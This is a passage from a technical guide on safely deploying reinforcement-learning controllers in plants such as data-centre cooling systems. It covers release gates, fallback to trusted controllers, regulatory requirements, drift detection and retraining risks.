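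All three of the detector's misses came in one run, where the reward fell by 6 to 13%, less than the 15% needed to trigger it. Both rules would also miss a slow decline. If every version is 5% worse than the last, each passes the gate. The detector compares each version with the one two rounds earlier, so it measures a drop of just under 10% and is never triggered. After ten versions the reward is down 40%. A release rule should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the original incumbent.

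These rates don't transfer to a cooling plant. A simulator can run 60 episodes for each new version, but on a real plant that would take two months if each episode lasts a day. BCOOLER's team retrained its model every day, so a plant's gate has to rely mostly on logs and simulators. Random noise is also unlike the faults that retraining tends to cause, such as poor decisions in summer after training on data from a mild spring.

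However, any such gate involves a trade-off between wrong rejections, wrong acceptances and the number of episodes. If the reward varies by 40% from episode to episode and each version runs for 30 episodes, chance alone makes this gate reject about 17% of versions that are exactly as good as the current one and accept about 17% of those that are 20% worse. With 120 episodes per version, both figures fall to about 3%. Changing the threshold instead reduces one error but increases the other.

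Qin and colleagues also report a mistake in their own pass condition, which judged their safety filter by how many violations it prevented. The filter prevented 98 to 100% of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so by replacing most commands with zeros, and the robot completed no tasks. One cause was a forbidden zone that covered part of the robot's normal workspace, and another was a software error that gave the filter the wrong position for the arm. The task results alone are weak evidence of harm, because four of the tasks used untrained policies and the only measured fall in success was from 2% to zero. But even with the correct positions, the filter discarded 75 to 100% of commands, which makes it unusable.

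Two checks would have caught these faults: whether the filter permits a run known to be good, and whether its inputs match the real sensor readings. A plant operator can do the first check by running a month of the existing controller's normal commands through a new filter and counting how many it blocks.

### Handing control back

The fallback returns control to the incumbent or to a known safe setting. CISA recommends setting thresholds for it but gives no values. For a cooling plant, they might be:

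- a room temperature too close to the limit for the incumbent to recover
- two steps in a row without a valid command
- a missing or frozen reading from a sensor that the safety filter needs
- an hour in which the filter changes more than 20% of commands, or any step on which it finds no permitted action
- weather or load outside the range of the training data
- a decision by anyone on shift

Operators should be able to use the last trigger without asking the vendor or a manager. CISA advises buyers to specify in the contract when they can switch AI features off, and to ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. The software that detects missing commands should run on site, since a network failure may have stopped the commands.

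The first trigger has to act early enough. In the earlier chiller example, the limit was 25 °C, the room warmed by 0.3 °C per step with the chiller off, and a restarted chiller took four steps to have any effect. If the sensor can also read 0.2 °C too low, the highest safe threshold is

$$25 - 0.2 - 0.3 - 4 \times 0.3 = 23.3\ °\text{C}$$

where the single 0.3 covers the warming between one check and the next.

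The *Simplex architecture* is a standard pattern for using software that nobody can fully verify. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller, here the learned policy, with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor switches to the trusted one when a measured condition is met. Unlike a safety filter, which corrects single actions, Simplex replaces the whole controller. Engineers have to verify only the trusted controller, the monitor and the switch, so they can update the policy without repeating that work.

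Handing control back to a trusted controller is safe only if that controller can recover from every state in which the monitor might switch. An incumbent with a ten-year record may not be able to, because the record covers only states that the incumbent produced. If the learned policy has been running the plant warmer than the incumbent ever did, the incumbent takes over in conditions it has never handled. Engineers should test handovers from the edges of the permitted range during the canary release.

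Switching to a standby PID controller can also cause trouble, because the controller may have kept adding up the gap between its own setpoint and the temperature that the policy maintains. When it takes over hours later, it responds to the accumulated error with an extreme command. Engineers prevent this by making the standby controller track the current commands, so that it starts from them. After a fallback, control should stay with the incumbent until a person has found the cause. Otherwise, control may keep switching back and forth between the two controllers and wear out the equipment.

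The fallback also deteriorates if nobody uses it. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Qin and colleagues note that old versions of a policy may no longer suit an environment that has changed since their training. A pump replacement or an extension to the building can also make the incumbent's rules outdated. A switchback test exercises the handover regularly but mostly at convenient times, so operators should also practise it on a hot afternoon and with the network cable unplugged.

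### What official bodies ask for

CISA's guidance is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure. It covers "operational technology", meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. CISA and its partner agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Nobody can approve a dozen settings every five minutes, so for fast controllers the more practical advice is to use safety thresholds and independent sensors to decide when a person must step in.

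The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules probably don't cover most controllers that only save energy. Those rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

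Under the amended Act, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. On a plain reading, an energy-saving policy backed by independent alarms and interlocks is outside the definition. A learned safety filter may be inside it, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

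The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an infrastructure system must meet three conditions to be high-risk. It must be a safety component, and it must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a network that supplies power, heat, gas or water. The authorities must also have designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The draft classes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid if other systems handle the core safety functions. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the final version may differ.

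Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in service, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs.

A high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator who plans to extend such a controller from one room to a whole site after the 2027 date should first check whether that counts as a significant change.

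## Detecting change after release and responding to it

A controller that passed every test before release can still fail later because the plant, its users and its sensors keep changing. Some of these changes leave no trace in the records, so no single check is enough.

### What changes, and how it shows

| What changes | Example | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A customer's traffic doubles | Inputs outside the range of the training data |
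| Equipment | A pump loses efficiency | Normal inputs, but prediction errors that lean one way |
| Sensors | A thermometer drifts by 1 °C | One reading that disagrees with related ones |
| Limits | New servers tolerate less heat | Nothing in the sensor data |
| The controller's own data | The policy settles on a few settings | A shrinking spread of logged settings |
| Other controllers | Two programs adjust the same service | Settings that keep moving while demand is steady |

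Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, sorts changes by whether they come from outside, from the learner's own actions, or from both. Statisticians also distinguish *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but each action still has the same effect, from *concept drift*, in which the effects change. Growing demand usually causes covariate shift, which leaves old records valid, while a worn pump usually causes concept drift, which makes them misleading.

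Changes in the safe limits are the hardest to notice. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a self-driving car whose 40 mph speed limit was chosen for its test environment. That limit is dangerously slow on a highway and dangerously fast off-road. In a data centre, suppose the operator replaces servers that tolerate air at 27 °C with ones that need 25 °C. The policy still keeps the room at 27 °C, and every monitor shows normal operation. Only someone who knows about the purchase can correct the limit, so the procedure for replacing equipment should include a review of the limits.

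### Two controllers on one system

Kubernetes has one autoscaler that sets the number of copies of a program and another that sets the size of each copy. Qiu and colleagues report that the two work independently and can produce many tiny copies.

In an invented example, a service needs two processor cores in total and runs as two copies, each with a limit of two cores. One autoscaler adjusts the number of copies to keep utilisation at 50%, which is its starting level. A second adjusts the limit and, because each copy uses only one core, cuts it to 1.2 cores. Utilisation rises to 83%, so the first autoscaler increases the number of copies to four. Each copy then uses half a core, so the second autoscaler cuts the limit to 0.6 cores, and the first increases the number of copies to seven. Both autoscalers followed their rules correctly, and demand stayed the same throughout.

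AWARE avoids this conflict by using one policy to set both the number of copies and their size. If an RL controller must share a plant with another automatic program, engineers should log both programs' commands on one timeline, because neither log shows the problem on its own.

### What a change costs

Qiu and colleagues also measured how much performance an RL autoscaler loses when its workload changes. They trained an agent on one application until it stopped improving, then changed the application, the size of its data or the pattern of requests.

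| Change | Drop in reward | Episodes to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| A different application | 45.6% | About 230 |
| Larger files | 12.8% | About 70 |
| Other larger inputs, such as images or tables | 15.6–19.9% | – |
| Requests fall from a high to a low rate | 19.9% | About 98 |
| Requests rise from a low to a high rate | 21.8% | About 107 |

At 100 decisions per episode, a cooling plant controller that acted every five minutes and learned at the same rate per episode would need 37 days to recover from the rise in demand and 80 days to learn a new application, by which time the season would have changed.

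After each episode, AWARE calculates the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards. It starts retraining if the mean falls below one threshold or the standard deviation rises above another, and stops once both are back within bounds. The team set the tolerance at a 2.6% drop in reward. With a smaller tolerance, the agent retrained constantly, and with a much larger one, it behaved like an agent that never retrains. In tests with seven kinds of change, AWARE had 3.1 times fewer SLO violations than an agent without retraining, and its reward was 3.6% below that of a fully retrained policy.

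To shorten the retraining, AWARE gives the policy a description of its workload as an additional input. A second neural network produces this description by condensing the 20 episodes with the highest rewards so far into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Workloads that respond similarly to extra memory, or have similar daily patterns, get similar embeddings, so the policy can reuse what it learned on similar workloads.

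The team trained both networks on 800 synthetic applications and tested them on 200 others. AWARE adapted 5.5 times faster than FIRM's method, which starts retraining from the old policy's network weights. But all 1,000 applications combine the same 16 building blocks, so the test applications resembled the training ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a workload outside the learned range still needs further training.

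### Four ways to detect a change

*Input tests* compare current readings with the training data. The simplest version flags any reading outside its past range, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary readings. The Mahalanobis distance catches those:

$$D^2 = (x - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - m)$$

Here $x$ is the current list of readings, $m$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. Suppose outdoor temperature and cooling load have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is about 4. If the temperature is two standard deviations above average and the load is two below, $D^2$ is 80. Input tests can raise an alarm before any harm occurs, but they also flag conditions that are new but harmless, and they miss a worn pump if its readings resemble the training data.

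*Prediction error* reveals the worn pump. Engineers compare each forecast with what happened next and keep a running sum of the errors $e$:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\ S + e - k)$$

Suppose errors in predicted power average zero with a standard deviation of 2 kW, and wear adds 2 kW to actual power. A single error of 2 kW would not stand out. With $k = 1$ and an alarm at 20 kW, the sum rises by about 1 kW per step after the change, so the alarm comes after about 100 minutes. If the errors are independent, false alarms come about once every 16 months. In practice, errors tend to persist from one step to the next, which makes false alarms more frequent.

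A model that engineers retrain every day, like BCOOLER's, adapts to gradual equipment wear, so its errors stay small and don't reveal the wear. To detect it, engineers need to run a frozen copy of an older model alongside the current one.

*Disagreement between models* measures how unfamiliar the situation is to the policy's own networks. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies this to a simulated local power network, where an RL policy controls generators, batteries and transformers. Several networks each predict the full range of possible returns, not just the average. The disagreement among $B$ predictions is

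$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \int_0^1 \left[q_b(\tau) - \bar q(\tau)\right]^2 d\tau$$

where $q_b(\tau)$ is the return that prediction $b$ expects to exceed with probability $1-\tau$, and $\bar q(\tau)$ is the average of these values.

Suppose two networks both predict a daily return of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The average predicted variance is 100, and the disagreement between the networks, measured as the variance of their mean predictions, is zero. This is ordinary risk. If one network instead predicts 80 and the other 120, each with a standard deviation of 2, the average variance is only 4 but the disagreement is 400, which suggests conditions that the training data did not cover.

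In Zhang's tests, disagreement was only slightly better than input tests at recognising changed conditions, but much better at ranking how harmful they were. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while those of the input tests were slightly negative. For constraint costs, its correlation was 0.46 and theirs were about 0.1 or less. An operator can therefore learn from an input test that something has changed, but not whether it matters.

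*Monitoring rewards and constraints* measures the harm directly, but only after it has begun. Rewards also fall in a heat wave, even if no policy could do better. Engineers should therefore compare the reward with the value predicted from past records for the same weather and load. For constraints, a shrinking margin or a rise in the share of commands altered by the safety filter gives an earlier warning than violations do.

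### False alarms and delay

A sensitive detector reacts quickly but often interrupts a policy that is working well. One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row. Suppose a test flags 5% of readings in normal operation, 60% after a large change and 20% after a small one. With independent readings every five minutes, the average times are:

| Flags in a row before an alarm | Time between false alarms | Delay after a large change | Delay after a small change |
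|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 hours | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 1.5 days | 22 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 3 | 29 days | 45 minutes | 13 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 years | 84 minutes | 2.7 days |

Going from three flags to four cuts false alarms by a factor of 20 but delays the response to a small change by more than two days.

In a real plant, suspicious readings come in clusters. If the test flags 40% of readings on hot but normal afternoons, a rule that requires three flags raises a false alarm after about two hours of such weather. Engineers should therefore choose the rule by testing candidates on at least a year of past records.

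### Online safety assurance

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) made an early attempt to combine detection with fallback. They used Pensieve, the video-streaming policy that had failed to beat a simple rule on Puffer, and switched to a simple rule when a detector raised an alarm. They compared three detectors. The first checked for unfamiliar network speeds and raised an alarm only after three flags in a row. The second measured disagreement among five separately trained policies, and the third measured disagreement among five value functions for one policy.

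The team trained and tested Pensieve on six sets of network speeds, two recorded and four artificial. It beat the simple rule when the training and test data came from the same set. Otherwise, it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

Rotman and colleagues tuned the detectors to perform equally well in familiar conditions, then compared them on all 30 mismatched pairs. Every detector improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst results. In familiar conditions, the detectors performed worse than Pensieve but better than the rule.

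Disagreement among policies worked worst, and on average did worse than random choice. The researchers suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good strategies. The policies would then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the team would have had to set a threshold that tolerated more disagreement. The input test had the best average and worst-case results, while disagreement among value functions had the best single result. That fits Zhang's finding that a detector that estimates harm can leave the policy in control when a change is harmless, which earns more reward but is riskier if the estimate is wrong.

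None of these detectors is designed to find mistakes that a policy makes in familiar conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) presents REGUARD, which searches for conditions where an RL controller does far worse than the best of several simple rules. The worst cases tend to involve the same few mistakes. One controller, for example, repeatedly sent small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. REGUARD then corrects the controller only in the risky states it has found.

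### Fallback, retraining or a robust policy

Fallback takes effect immediately and needs no new data. Zhang set the threshold so that 90% of the simulated cases where the policy had done badly would trigger a handover. On separate test episodes, this threshold triggered a handover in 75.8% and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in the critical cases. With a threshold set to catch 80% of the bad cases, these figures fell to 61.5% and 88.0%.

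If the harm had been spread evenly, handing over 76% of episodes would have removed about 76% of it, so the detector did help pick out the more harmful episodes. But the policy controlled only a quarter of the episodes. A plant with that rate all year would run mostly on its fallback, and its operator should ask whether the policy is worth keeping. Zhang's fallback was also an optimiser with a model of the network, which may cope with new conditions better than fixed rules would. For robots, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP, a system in which language models help choose among several fallback strategies.

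An operator can also prepare the policy for change before release. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained policies against three altered simulators at once. For each action, the value functions assume whichever simulator gives the worst result:

$$V(s) = r + \gamma \min_p \mathbb{E}_p\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V_C(s) = c + \gamma \max_p \mathbb{E}_p\left[V_C(s')\right]$$

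$V$ estimates the return, $V_C$ estimates the total cost, and $p$ runs over the simulators. The Lagrange multiplier also responds to the worst-case cost.

The team tested the policies on six simulated balancing and walking tasks, each with at least nine alterations that were new to the policy, such as a heavier pole or a longer leg. The average excess over the cost limit fell from 0.18 to 0.10 with one base algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with another, while reward rose by 9% and 26%, respectively. Policies trained for the worst-case reward but not the worst-case cost barely reduced the excess, so the cost needs its own worst-case estimate.

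An excess of 0.10 is still large, because the limit itself was 0.10 or 0.115 in the four tasks that the paper presents in detail. On one walking task, by contrast, the robust policies stayed far below the limit, which suggests that they were too cautious. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the alterations by hand, so the method protects best against changes that engineers can foresee, such as scale buildup in a condenser.

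Retraining makes sense when a change in demand or equipment is permanent, but not when a sensor is faulty, because the policy can learn to hold a false reading at the limit. Engineers should check a suspect sensor against an independent one before training on its data.

### How retraining can do harm

A retrained policy can forget rare conditions. If a plant retrains in January on the last 90 days of data, the training set contains no heat wave, and the network may lose what it learned in July. One remedy is to keep a permanent collection of rare events and test every new version on it. Old records need labels showing which equipment was in use, because they still describe the plant correctly after a change in demand but not after a pump replacement.

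The policy can also make its own training data less varied. Suppose it uses supply water at 8 °C in 99% of steps. Of the roughly 105,000 steps in a year's log, only about 1,000 would be at other temperatures, perhaps all from cool nights. A model trained on this log may not learn how changing the setting affects the system. BCOOLER's team found this fault in its first models. Engineers can check the spread of each setting before retraining, keep older and more varied records, and reserve a small share of steps for exploration within the safety filter's limits.

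In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies also forget their safety limits. In one benchmark, a robot arm must turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changes, but violations by a policy trained with CPO rose sharply when the task switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later.

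The researchers' own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current task, $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value after an earlier task, and $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was to the earlier task. Safe EWC avoided the jumps in violations but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom reaches the button may also seldom reach the mug, so having few violations is weak evidence that it retained the rule.

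The method did better with a simulated running robot that repeatedly lost and regained a leg. It had a lower average cost than CPO (393 compared with 496) and a slightly higher reward, although costs varied a lot across the five runs. In all of these tests, the limits allowed some violations, and the software was given the exact time of each task change, which software in a real plant would have to detect.

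### Adapting within the limits

Tomashevskiy divides the methods for safe learning under change into four groups. Passive methods keep the system in conditions that the change has not affected. Reactive methods update the policy from recent results, so they lag behind the change. A third group estimates a hidden description of the current conditions, much as AWARE does, and adapts the policy to it. Proactive methods also forecast how that description will change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies forecasting to the safety limits.

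Only two of the methods in the survey offer more than soft guarantees, which allow some violations. Both require knowing in advance what counts as unsafe, and that knowledge can become outdated as the plant changes. Most of the methods also assume that conditions change smoothly, which is true of scale building up in a pipe but not of a pump failing.

Tomashevskiy found no work that treated the speed of adaptation as a safety limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) has since proposed such a limit. Its framework, LILAC+, also adjusts safety limits to current and predicted conditions. An operator can calculate the time available to respond from how far the plant is from its limit and how fast a fault moves it closer. If a room is 1 °C below its limit and a fault warms it by 0.1 °C per five-minute step, the controller has 50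 minutes. Waiting for three flags in a row takes 45 minutes on average, so the operator needs a faster detector, a wider margin or a separate temperature trigger for the fallback.
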